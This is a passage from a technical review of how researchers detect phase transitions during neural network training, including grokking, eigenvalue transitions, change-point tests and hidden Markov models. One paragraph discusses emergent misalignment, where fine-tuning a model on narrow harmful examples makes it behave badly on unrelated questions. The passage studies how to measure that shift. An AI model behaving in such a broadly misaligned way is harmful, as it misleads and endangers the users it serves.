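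Their second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, $\hat\lambda$ fell, and the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to other parameters and may explain part of the fall in $\hat\lambda$. The standard examples in the theory involve a rising $\lambda$, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages where $\hat\lambda$ falls is an open problem.

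Other training seeds gave similar stages, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one run. But the theory defines $\lambda$ only at a minimum, and a network that is still training is not at one. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring $\lambda$ "extremely non-trivial" and tunes the settings of the random walk until the estimates are stable. Hoogland and colleagues also haven't shown that changes in $\lambda$ cause changes in ability, or that the stages become more distinct in larger models.

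*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact values of $\lambda$ for shallow networks with quadratic activations, in both the lazy and the feature-learning regimes. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the $nL$ terms cancel and the free energies differ by $(\lambda_a-\lambda_b)\log n$, so a solution that generalises can have lower free energy than one that memorises. This could explain why grokking goes from memorising to generalising, but not when it happens, since SGD may take a very long time to reach the solution with lower free energy, or never reach it, as in the toy model.

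### Saddle points and the weight penalty

Ersoy and colleagues found five jumps in error as they raised a penalty $\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights, and they trace the jumps to the shape of the error surface. Suppose a narrow valley at distance 2 from the origin has zero error and another at distance 1 has an error of 0.3. With the penalty, their losses are $4\beta$ and $0.3+\beta$. The distant valley has the lower loss until $\beta$ reaches 0.1, and beyond that the nearer one does. At $\beta=0.1$ the minimum loss has a kink, as the free energy does at a first-order transition, and the error jumps from 0 to 0.3.

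The error surface has to bend downwards somewhere between two such valleys. The penalty adds the same positive curvature in every direction, so the ridge between the valleys of the penalised loss becomes a saddle point, a maximum along the path between them and a minimum in other directions. When Ersoy and colleagues steered a network towards their fourth transition, one of the fifty largest curvatures of the error fell below zero, as this account predicts. Networks from three different random starts jumped at the same distances from the origin, and a tenfold larger learning rate didn't change those distances. This suggests that the jumps come from the error surface and not from the optimiser.

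They note that a network usually jumps at a somewhat larger $\beta$ than the one at which the valleys are equally deep, depending on the learning rate and the starting point. Water can similarly stay liquid below 0 °C.

The proposal has a control parameter, $\beta$, and an order parameter, either the error or the distance from the origin. Ersoy and colleagues tested one size of network, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The size test matters less here than for a magnet, though, because a network that settles at the lowest point of its loss can change discontinuously even if it has a single parameter. Physicists call this a zero-temperature transition. It doesn't need many parameters acting together, the collective behavior that the infinite limit captures in a magnet.

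### Eigenvalues that leave the random bulk

The clearest success comes from a linear network. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) study a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. Its entries start out random, with variance $\sigma_W^2/D$. If the matrix is large, the initial eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ fill a band called the random bulk, which has sharp edges at $\sigma_W^2(1\pm\sqrt r)^2$, where $r=N/D$. For a square matrix with $\sigma_W=1$, the band runs from 0 to 4.

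The network has to learn a target matrix $W^*$ that contains a single direction of strength 1. With a learning rate $\eta$ and unlimited data, each step gives

$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta)W_t+\eta W^*.$$

For $\eta$ below 1, the random part shrinks and the target grows. At first the target is hidden in the bulk. Once it is strong enough, one eigenvalue leaves the band, and its eigenvector begins to line up with the target. Mathematicians call this a BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Combining the formulas in the paper gives the step at which it happens:

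$$t_c=\frac{\ln\big(1+\sigma_W r^{1/4}\big)}{-\ln(1-\eta)}.$$

For a square matrix with $\sigma_W=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, $t_c$ is about 69 steps. The transition happens later with a larger starting variance and earlier with a larger learning rate.

This model meets all three requirements. The order parameter is the overlap between the eigenvector and the target. The control parameter can be training time, the learning rate or the starting variance, and the change becomes exact as the matrix grows to infinite size. At step 69, the target becomes detectable to someone who sees only the weight matrix. The loss curve has no unusual feature there, because the distance to the target shrinks by the same factor, $1-\eta$, at every step. A change can therefore satisfy the physicist's definition without any change in the pace of learning.

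Park, Bocchi and colleagues report that simulations with non-linear networks, mini-batches and real datasets support the same conclusions, although the exact formulas do not apply in these cases.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) computes the spectrum from a network's last ten or so parameter updates instead of its weights. Every measured singular value is at least about nine times the random-bulk threshold, so the threshold is no use here. Xu instead follows the largest gap between neighbouring singular values. Changes in this gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without. The gap is therefore a promising warning sign of grokking, but this doesn't establish that a phase transition occurs.

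### A phase diagram of language models

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use measurements from inside real language models. For each document and each layer they compute two numbers from the representations of the document's tokens. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the document's average representation and the average over other documents, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the tokens within the document. Then

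$$u=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C^2}},\qquad d_C=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}C^2}.$$

A large $u$ means that it is easy to tell from a token's representation which document it came from. The second number, $d_C$, counts the directions in which tokens vary, much as the effective rank does. As a document passes through the layers, its $u$ and $d_C$ trace a path across the plane.

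In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered a small central region near $u=1.08$ and $d_C=117$ within the first few layers and stayed there. Song and colleagues call this the working phase. In 156 untrained networks, the paths mostly kept moving outwards, which the researchers call the drifting phase. In 58 of these networks, the tokens of each document tended to collapse together, and in 90 the documents became hard to tell apart.

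A path can also cross the central region without stopping, so position alone doesn't settle the phase. Song and colleagues therefore fit an equation for how the path moves from layer to layer,

$$v_{t+1}=\alpha v_t+F(x_t)+\text{noise},$$

where $t$ counts layers, $x_t$ is the position on logarithmic axes and $v_t$ is the latest movement. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how far each layer continues the movement of the one before. It was about 0.29 in untrained networks and close to zero in trained ones. Near the centre, the average push $F$ drew the paths of trained models together but drove those of untrained networks apart along one direction.

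Song and colleagues then examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deeper-layer states in the working region rose from almost zero to a large majority, and $\alpha$ dropped from roughly 0.5 to near zero. They interpret this as a phase transition.

There is good evidence that the model changed, but weaker evidence that it changed abruptly. No public checkpoint exists between the two steps, so the change may have taken as many as 256 steps. That is only 0.2% of the 143,000-step run, but it doubles the amount of training the model had received. The share of states inside a boundary can also jump when many paths drift across it together, much as an all-or-nothing score jumps when answers improve slowly. The drop in $\alpha$ is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a boundary. A third measure, the rate at which neighbouring paths converge, became positive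 without a jump.

At step 0, before any training, 89% of the states were already in the working region. Song and colleagues still assign this checkpoint to the drifting phase, because its path was moving steadily in one direction and was only passing through the region. This decision seems right, but it means that the share, used as an order parameter, can't identify the phase by itself.

They followed only one model through training, so whether the change sharpens with size remains untested. They expect the band where the two phases overlap to narrow in deeper networks, so depth could serve as the system size. Repeating the measurement on Pythia models of different depths, with checkpoints saved every few steps between steps 256 and 512, would test whether the change sharpens with depth and how quickly it happens.

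### Distances between output distributions

All these proposals require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, try to avoid this by comparing everything a model might write. They vary some quantity $T$, such as the training step, in equal increments. For each candidate point between two values of $T$, they pool the model's output distributions at the $L$ values on the left into $P_{\text{left}}$ and those at the $L$ values on the right into $P_{\text{right}}$. Their preferred distance is equivalent to

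$$D=\frac12\sum_x\frac{\big(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\big)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts $x$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. If a model answers "True" 90% of the time on the left and 10% on the right, and "False" otherwise, $D$ is 0.64. A peak in $D$ marks a possible transition. In practice, Arnold and colleagues estimate the sum from generated texts, using the probabilities that the models assign to them.

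In their first demonstration, $T$ was a number in the prompt. They asked an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B whether $T$ is larger than 42, and $D$ peaked at 42. $D$ stayed flat for models without instruction tuning, which apparently couldn't do the comparison. When the prompt was just a number, $D$ peaked between 2020 and 2021 for Pythia models. The likely cause is trivial. These models encode numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two.

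Another experiment varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. For a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, $D$ had peaks near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues say the second is probably better described as a crossover, since it also appears in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency and has no interaction between words. A peak in $D$ therefore doesn't establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense, and they define a transition more loosely, as a rapid change in the distribution.

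To study training, Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. With $L=1$ and very short prompts, $D$ peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. They compared the checkpoints on either side of each outlier and confirmed that the output had changed at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been, so these peaks don't separate two lasting phases. Pooling six checkpoints on each side reduced the influence of outliers and left a large peak at the start of training and another near step 80,000. The weights of one layer also changed quickly around that step, which may be related.

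The choice of $L$ and of the spacing also affects the size of $D$. When the change between neighbouring points is small, $D$ grows with the square of the spacing, so doubling the spacing makes $D$ about four times as large. Peaks from runs with different checkpoint spacing are therefore not directly comparable.

An obvious place to look for such transitions is fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned, where a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, credit Turner and colleagues (2025) with finding phase transitions during such training. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at every checkpoint while fine-tuning it on medical or mathematical data. In the medical runs, false statements increased sharply early in training, and they report a clear lag between the traits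 they tracked. A single distance over all outputs could make two such changes look like one.

$D$ could also pick up changes unrelated to values. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect came from differences in response length. After the experimenters equalised the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A switch from long answers to short ones would produce a large $D$ even if a model's values had not changed.

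One remedy is to label each response as aligned or misaligned and compute $D$ on the labels as well as on the full text. Labelling discards information, so the distance between labels cannot exceed the distance between texts. If the text distance peaks where the label distance is small, most of the change is in something other than alignment, such as length or style.

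## Problems of measuring one checkpoint at a time

Most of the measures so far give one number for each checkpoint, such as sharpness, the Fisher trace or test accuracy, and researchers then look for a transition in the resulting curve. Zhou and colleagues argue that this misses part of what happens during training:

1. Most studies of transitions measure a property of the network at isolated training steps.
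2. A measurement at one step doesn't show how the property emerges, persists or disappears.
3. Some of the structure of training is therefore visible only when researchers compare the network at two different steps.

### Two paths with the same speed

We can support this conclusion with a simple example in which the eNTK is an arrow of length 1 that turns by 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) at every training step. The kernel distance between two arrows at an angle $\varphi$ is $1-\cos\varphi$, so the distance after one step is about 0.005.

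If the arrow keeps turning the same way, its tip follows a great circle. But the arrow could instead circle a fixed axis, always 0.1 radian away from it. It would turn just as far at each step, yet it would be back near its starting point after six steps, and no two of its positions would be more than 0.2 radian apart.

| Steps apart | Distance on the great circle | Distance in the cone |
|---|---|---|
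| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.015 |

The arrow's length and its one-step speed are the same in both cases, so plotting either of them against time would give two identical flat lines. Only the longer gaps tell the two cases apart. (A real kernel couldn't follow the great circle for long, because two eNTKs are never more than 90 degrees apart, and it would reach that limit after about 16 steps.)

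### How well the argument holds

Researchers were already comparing pairs of training steps before 2025. Fort and colleagues had measured kernel velocity in 2020, and both they and Frankle and colleagues had trained copies of a network with different SGD noise. By then researchers were also drawing heat maps of the distance between every pair of checkpoints. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) instead used older checkpoints to detect when the stream of training data had changed. Zhou and colleagues list several of these precedents, and they take their measure of changes in parameter direction from Singh and colleagues.

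Researchers usually measure a network at many checkpoints, since one can't show how a property emerges. A series of test accuracy measurements shows fairly well how accuracy emerges, but not whether the network keeps giving the same answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell in every size but the largest. Over the same period, the answers at each checkpoint agreed more and more with those at the final checkpoint. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the final checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself, but the accuracy curve alone doesn't show that the models were settling on their answers.

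Reducing a checkpoint to a single number causes the loss of information, so the conclusion that some structure is visible only across two times is too strong. Kernel distance is computed from two saved checkpoints alone, so a complete set of checkpoints contains all the information it uses. A well-chosen point-wise number can even separate the two paths in the example. Suppose a researcher fixes a reference kernel before training, perhaps one built from the correct labels, and it happens to match the starting kernel. Its cosine with the current kernel falls to 0.54 after ten steps on the great circle but never drops below 0.98 in the cone. A point-wise number can also sometimes predict an interval-wise one, as the Fisher trace did for sensitivity to blur.

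Measuring one checkpoint at a time is a bigger problem in experiments where researchers disturb a run and compare the outcomes later. They can't tell from a saved checkpoint how the disturbed run would have continued, and they have to train further to find out.

As with kernel velocity, the result depends on the interval between checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between the representations at consecutive checkpoints and found that it grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then shrank. But the early Pythia checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, so each gap is as long as all the training before it, and part of the early growth may just reflect the longer gaps. The researchers also note that the angle roughly follows the learning rate.

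### Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

After step 512, Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and researchers often use only some of them. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27, including consecutive checkpoints at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. With Pythia's batch size, that is roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400, so the whole change could happen between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and look like a jump. For OLMo 3, a more recent open model, the 2026 paper has one gap of 512,000 steps between checkpoints and another of 814 steps.

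A series of checkpoints can only place a change between two steps. If the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, the change could have happened anywhere between one step and twice that step. If checkpoints are evenly spaced, the uncertainty is a fixed number of steps, which matters most early in training. Choosing checkpoints by eye leaves even less evidence. Bayazit and colleagues used accuracy and a heat map of activation similarity to pick four checkpoints per model for their crosscoders, so the crosscoders can't show when a change happened between those checkpoints.

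The choice of time axis matters too. Zhao notes that plots of grokking often use a logarithmic axis because the delay can be so long. Such an axis can also create an apparent transition. Suppose accuracy follows

$$A(t)=1-e^{-t/1000}.$$

On a linear axis the curve is steepest at the start and flattens from then on. On a logarithmic axis it looks like an S that rises from 10% to 90% between steps 105 and 2,303. Its slope on that axis is $t\,dA/dt$, which is largest at step 1,000, although nothing special happens to the network at that step.

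Van der Wal and colleagues describe an initial learning phase from step 1,000 to step 10,000 and a "critical" one from step 10,000 to step 100,000. The boundaries are powers of ten, where a logarithmic axis has its main gridlines, and the critical phase covers 63% of the run. The division is convenient for description but isn't good evidence of a change of regime at these steps.

### Smoothing and thresholds

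Researchers don't agree on how to date even a transition as visible as grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) smooths test accuracy over five readings and places the onset where the smoothed accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum and stays above that level for three checkpoints. For one task where accuracy starts near chance, the threshold is 60% instead. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% accuracy at three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can repeatedly cross a threshold at high learning rates.

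In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) date grokking to the first test accuracy reading of at least 95%. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97 and asked whether grokking comes before or after the effective rank of the weight matrices falls. Average test accuracy was already 16% three thousand steps before the 95% onset. A 5% threshold would therefore typically date grokking more than 3,000 steps earlier, which is a large shift given that the earliest onset was at step 6,500.

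The choice of threshold can even reverse the order of events. Mehendale and Chopra found that the effective rank of one matrix began its sharp drop on average 1,888 steps before the 95% onset, but after accuracy first reached 10% in 28 of 29 runs. Whether this compression comes before or after grokking also depends on which point of the drop is used, because the rank fell fastest 905 steps after the 95% onset. They have better evidence than this timing that compression doesn't cause grokking. When they limited the rank of that matrix from the start of training, grokking came no sooner than in a control with the same factorised form but no limit.

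Smoothing also shifts the measured date of a transition. If accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% between two readings, a five-reading average centred on each point turns the jump into a ramp of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The smoothed curve then crosses a 5% threshold two readings too early and a 95% threshold two readings too late. With readings every 250 steps, each error is 500 steps.

These choices matter most for claims of early warning. Mehendale and Chopra tested a detector that sounds an alarm when the hidden units' weights become much more periodic than during a baseline window at the start of training. In a small fully connected network, windows of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps gave median warnings of 10,000, 7,500 and 2,500 steps. Each window and its warning add up to 12,500 steps because the alarm went off as soon as the window ended. The alarm also went off in every network that had only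 memorised random labels.

The researchers tried 63 combinations of metric, window and threshold on this network. Only one gave an early alarm in every run without false alarms, and they treat it as exploratory. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also argues that a warning time means little without the false-alarm rate.

### Runs that change at different steps

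In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, every run that grokked had memorised its training data by step 250, but grokking began anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. At step 10,000, average test accuracy was 57% with a standard deviation of 40 points, because some runs had already grokked and others hadn't.

Mehendale and Chopra address this problem by shifting each run so that its onset falls at time zero, then averaging the runs. This works well for effective rank, which is not used to choose time zero. It is less informative for accuracy, because aligning the curves where they cross 95% guarantees that their average crosses there too. Alignment also leaves out runs that never grok, so Mehendale and Chopra examined those separately and found much less compression.

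As a further precaution, they fixed their dating rule on one set of runs and then tested it on 15 new ones. The steepest fall in rank came 964 steps after the onset in the original runs and 850 steps after it in the new ones. The rule ignores the first 4,000 steps, when weight decay shrinks the random starting weights and lowers the rank whether or not the network later groks. That cutoff is reasonable, but someone who chose it after seeing all the results could pick one that gave a convenient date.

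### Counting transitions in ResNets

A study from September 2026 shows what can happen when a single threshold defines a transition. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, took image classifiers with 18, 50 and 101 layers, already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on other photographs for 50 epochs. Every five epochs he measured class separability in each of four blocks of layers:

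$$\mathrm{Sep}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}S_B}{\operatorname{tr}S_W+\operatorname{tr}S_B}.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}S_B$ measures how far the average activations of the classes lie from the overall average, and $\operatorname{tr}S_W$ measures how far individual examples lie from the average of their class. Separability is 0 if all classes have the same average and 1 if every example's activations equal its class average. In the study, a transition is counted whenever separability in any block has changed by more than 5% of its initial value since the last reading.

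This rule does not require a sudden change. If separability rises steadily by 6% of its initial value between readings, every reading counts as a transition. Taking readings twice as often would halve each change to 3%, so none would count.

With readings every five epochs, a run can have at most nine or ten transitions. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 0.7 and ResNet-101 averaged 8.7, so almost every ResNet-101 reading counted as a "phase transition". The count seems to measure how much the representations change overall rather than how often training enters a new regime. Jithendrakumar also reports that the timing of transitions agrees across seeds to within one epoch, but this is unsurprising when nearly every reading counts as a transition.

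Runs with more transitions had lower test accuracy. The correlations below are for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and CIFAR-10-C, which tests on corrupted images. The last column compares only runs of the same architecture.

| Dataset | Runs | Correlation | Within the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
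| CIFAR-10-C | 15 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. Deeper networks had more transitions and usually lower accuracy, which is enough to produce the strong correlations.

Jithendrakumar puts more weight on a different control, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly with depth and leaves a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100. A straight line fits badly there, because accuracy fell by 7.6 points from 18 to 50 layers but by only 2.9 points from 50 to 101. The average transition count followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.8 at 18 layers to 7.8 at 50 and staying at 7.8 at 101. The count can therefore correlate with the variation in accuracy that the line leaves unexplained, even if it contains no information about individual runs.

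The study tried only one threshold and kept no record of the separability values, so nobody can recount the transitions with another. A new threshold could easily change how the runs rank by number of transitions. At a threshold of 5%, a run with eight changes of 6% has more transitions than a run with one change of 20%, but at 10% it has fewer. Jithendrakumar argues that rank correlations give similar results, which would make the exact threshold unimportant as long as it preserved this ranking.

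### Change-point tests

Statisticians have formal methods for dating a change in a series of readings. The classical CUSUM test, which *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) describes, assumes that the readings scatter around one mean up to some point and around another mean afterwards. For each possible change point $t$ in a series of $T$ readings, it computes

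$$C_t=\sqrt{\frac{t(T-t)}{T}}\;\big|\bar x_{\text{after}}-\bar x_{\text{before}}\big|$$

and reports a change if the largest value exceeds a threshold. The square root allows for the fact that a mean of few readings is unreliable.

PELT (pruned exact linear time) can find several changes in a series. It divides the series into segments to minimise the total misfit within them plus a fixed penalty for each boundary. If the misfit is the sum of squared distances from each segment's mean, a boundary in the middle lowers it from 1.5 to 0 for the jump 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and from 0.70 to 0.16 for the steady climb 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1. With a penalty of 0.3, PELT puts exactly one boundary in each series, in the middle. A boundary therefore shows only that a single constant level fits badly, and the change may have been gradual.

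*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies PELT to groups of AI agents rather than to training. It first removes any straight-line trend, and it treats each boundary as only a candidate until another measure changes with it. Checking boundaries against another measure would also work well for training, but removing a straight-line trend would help less because learning curves usually bend.

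Two tests can also place a change at very different steps in the same data. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained Meta's OPT language model on 100 million words and saved it at irregular intervals up to step 30,800. They looked for the step at which the model began to treat grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently, in 67 categories of grammar. In nine categories, the model came to prefer the grammatical sentences only late in training. For these nine, CUSUM placed the change at step 20,367 on average, while a method from the software library ruptures placed it at step 6,994.

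The details of both methods may explain much of the disagreement. The CUSUM formula in the paper leaves out the square root, so it can pick points near either end of the run by chance, and many of the CUSUM dates are as early as step 350 or as late as step 30,000. The ruptures dates listed in the paper all fall on five checkpoints. By default, ruptures considers only every fifth reading as a possible boundary, which would produce this pattern if the researchers kept that setting. Manna and colleagues conclude that the main grammatical structure is in place by around step 6,000, but these dates can't establish that figure precisely.

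Both tests use the order of the readings but not the number of steps between them, so the spacing of checkpoints affects the result. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, applied PELT to a measure of how steeply linguistic information builds up from layer to layer. PELT detected a change in Pythia-410M at step 256, where the average steepness rose from 39.6 to 66.0, but none in Pythia-1.4B. The gaps between the 19 checkpoints roughly doubled each time, so PELT was in effect working on a logarithmic time axis.

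Rahbar uses a more informative test for changes across layers. It compares how well a straight line, an S-curve and a sudden jump fit the data, penalising extra parameters. Applying the same test across training steps would directly show whether a jump fits better than a smooth curve.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model can use many metrics at once. It assumes that training passes through a small number of unobserved states, each with its own typical values. If $z_t$ is the list of metrics at checkpoint $t$ and $s_t$ is the state, then

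$$z_t\mid(s_t=k)\;\sim\;\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A fitting procedure estimates the means $\mu_k$, the covariances $\Sigma_k$ and the probabilities of moving between states, and then assigns a state to each checkpoint.

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023) introduced this method for training runs. Hu, Chen and colleagues computed 14 metrics from the weights, such as their overall size and variance, for 40 runs of each task. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. In modular addition, some runs went directly from the starting state to the one where they generalised, while slower runs passed through one or two "detour" states. When the researchers added layer normalisation and used smaller batches, the network learned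 about 30 times faster and every run followed the same path.

The method is good at showing how runs differ, but it can't reliably show that a change is abrupt. Each state has fixed typical values, so the model represents a steady drift as a series of jumps. Hu and colleagues describe learning on CIFAR-100 as smooth, yet their model divides it into a chain of states, with the size of the weights growing at every transition. The model can also miss a phase transition. In modular addition, the drop in training loss when the network memorises its examples is a phase transition by their definition, but it takes place within a single state.

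The dates in *PolyPythias* look like such a staircase. Van der Wal and colleagues used five states for every model size. In the smallest model, the transitions came at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 of 143,000, so each of the last four states lasted between 33,000 and 36,000 steps. Steady drift would produce nearly equal pieces like these. The dates varied by only a few thousand steps between seeds, but steady drift at a similar rate in every run would explain that too. (The paper's text dates the second and third transitions to between steps 1,000 and 10,000, whereas its table puts them between 18,000 and 73,000.)

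In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) fitted one five-state model to Pythia-style runs that received the same text in different orders, for example starting with the texts that use the rarest words. The runs all passed through the same sequence of states and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. They conclude that reordering the data doesn't create new phases. The shared sequence is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because runs that changed gradually along the same path at different speeds would also pass through the same states in the same order, even if training had no distinct phases.

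Some versions of the method fix the order of the states in advance. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), which tries to recover changes in the training data from a network's weights, allows a run only to stay in its current state or move to the next. This restriction suits data that never return to an earlier condition, but it would hide any return by the run to an earlier state.

Two of the 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias* entered one state early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier state, around the time their accuracy dropped sharply. They had left the usual path long before that drop, so the hidden states showed a problem before accuracy did. The states were of little use for forecasting, though, because reliably predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

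## Comparing states across an interval: the chaos and cone effects

Zhou and colleagues studied training by comparing pairs of network states. They perturbed runs to find when a tiny change stops mattering, which they call the chaos effect. They also tracked how far the eNTK moves afterwards, which they call the cone effect. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the 160-epoch schedule described earlier, and they report times in iterations. If the batches held 128 images, as is common for these networks, an epoch is about 391 iterations and the whole run about 62,500.

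### Four matrices

Each of their four measures fills a matrix with one entry for every pair of training steps $i$ and $j$. Parameter dissimilarity compares the weights themselves:

$$C_{ij}=1-\frac{\langle\theta_i,\theta_j\rangle}{\lVert\theta_i\rVert\,\lVert\theta_j\rVert}.$$

The other three are the kernel distance $S_{ij}$, the loss barrier $B_{ij}$ and the disagreement rate $D_{ij}$, defined as before. Zhou and colleagues compute the barrier on test images.

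| Matrix | What it compares | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Weights | They differ only in overall size |
| $S$ | eNTKs | They differ only in overall size |
| $B$ | Loss on the straight line between two networks | The line never rises above the endpoints' average |
| $D$ | Predicted classes of test images | The networks agree on every image |

Parameter dissimilarity comes from work on the direction of training paths. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) plotted the cosine between every pair of checkpoints as a "trajectory map", where stretches of similar weights appear as dark blocks.

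### The chaos effect

Zhou and colleagues trained twin networks from the same starting weights with the same SGD noise. At iteration $t_0$ they added a tiny change $\epsilon$ to one twin's weights, and at a later iteration $t_1$ they compared the twins. Because they varied both times, they could test whether and when the twins diverge.

In VGG-16, a substantial barrier appeared only if $t_0$ was at or before iteration 2,500 and $t_1$ was after it. The disagreement rate had a similar pattern. In ResNet-20, the change came at about iterations 100 to 500. Zhou and colleagues call this the inflection point and conjecture that it marks the end of a chaotic regime. (They mean sensitivity to small changes, since they did not test for the exponential growth that the strict definition requires.)

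The limit on $t_0$ marks when sensitivity to the disturbance ends, and the limit on $t_1$ marks when barriers first appear. If both fall at 2,500, twins disturbed at iteration 2,400 separate almost at once, whereas twins disturbed at the start stay connected for 2,500 iterations. The time of separation would then depend on the stage of training and not on the time since the disturbance, which would be good evidence that something changes at that stage. But Zhou and colleagues state only for which values of $t_0$ and $t_1$ barriers can appear, so twins disturbed just before iteration 2,500 may well take longer to separate.

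The size of the disturbance is unclear. The paper gives it as $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_0=10^{-7}$, which can't be literally true, because this norm counts the non-zero entries of $\epsilon$ and is always a whole number. Perhaps each weight changed by $10^{-7}$, or perhaps the whole change had a Euclidean length of $10^{-7}$. For ResNet-20's 270,000 weights, the first change would be about 520 times as large as the second. The second would barely alter the stored weights. Spread evenly, it would move each weight by about $2\times10^{-10}$, but standard 32-bit numbers near 0.05 are about $4\times10^{-9}$ apart, so a weight of that size would round back to its old value.

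The finding doesn't depend on this one experiment. Kwok and colleagues scaled their disturbances to the initial weights and also found that ResNet-20 was extremely sensitive at the start of training and much less so 0.5% of the way through. Zhou and colleagues' range for ResNet-20 would be 0.2% to 0.8% of their run.

Kwok and colleagues checked that undisturbed twins stay identical, but Zhou and colleagues report no such check. Rounding differences on a graphics processor can be about as large as their disturbance, so if they copied the network at $t_0$, rounding after that point would act as a second disturbance. The inflection point would still show when the network lost sensitivity, but the experiment would not show that a change as small as $\epsilon$ was enough to make the twins diverge.

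### Whether the path changes direction

Zhou and colleagues also located the inflection point using parameter dissimilarity. For VGG-16, $C_{t_0,t_1}$ was highest at $t_1=2{,}500$ whatever the value of $t_0$, and they conclude that the path changes direction there.

It is hard to tell which networks this compares, because the paper's discussion describes $\theta_{t_0}$ and $\theta_{t_1}$ in one run, but the caption describes twins at $t_1$. If the comparison is within one run, a peak at iteration 2,500 would mean that the weights later turned back towards their earlier direction. If it is between twins, the peak would mean that their weights pointed furthest apart at that iteration and then drew closer, although the barrier between them appears only after that.

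$C$ measures the direction of the weights from the origin, not the direction in which they move, so it can be nonzero even when the weights move in a straight line. For example, a network with two weights that moves straight from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ has a dissimilarity of 0.29.

The angle between successive updates is a better test for a bend. Singh and colleagues measured this angle from epoch to epoch for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It became obtuse soon after training began, which means each epoch partly reversed the previous epoch's movement. It became acute right after each learning-rate cut. They relate the reversals to oscillations along the steepest direction of the loss, as happens at the edge of stability. By this measure, the path zigzags for much of training and has no single turning point.

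As further evidence, Zhou and colleagues computed the kernel distance between every pair of checkpoints in an ordinary run, a measurement that doesn't involve twins or parameter directions. The kernel changed a great deal at first and much less later, and for ResNet-20 the slowdown again fell between iterations 100 and 500.

### The cone effect

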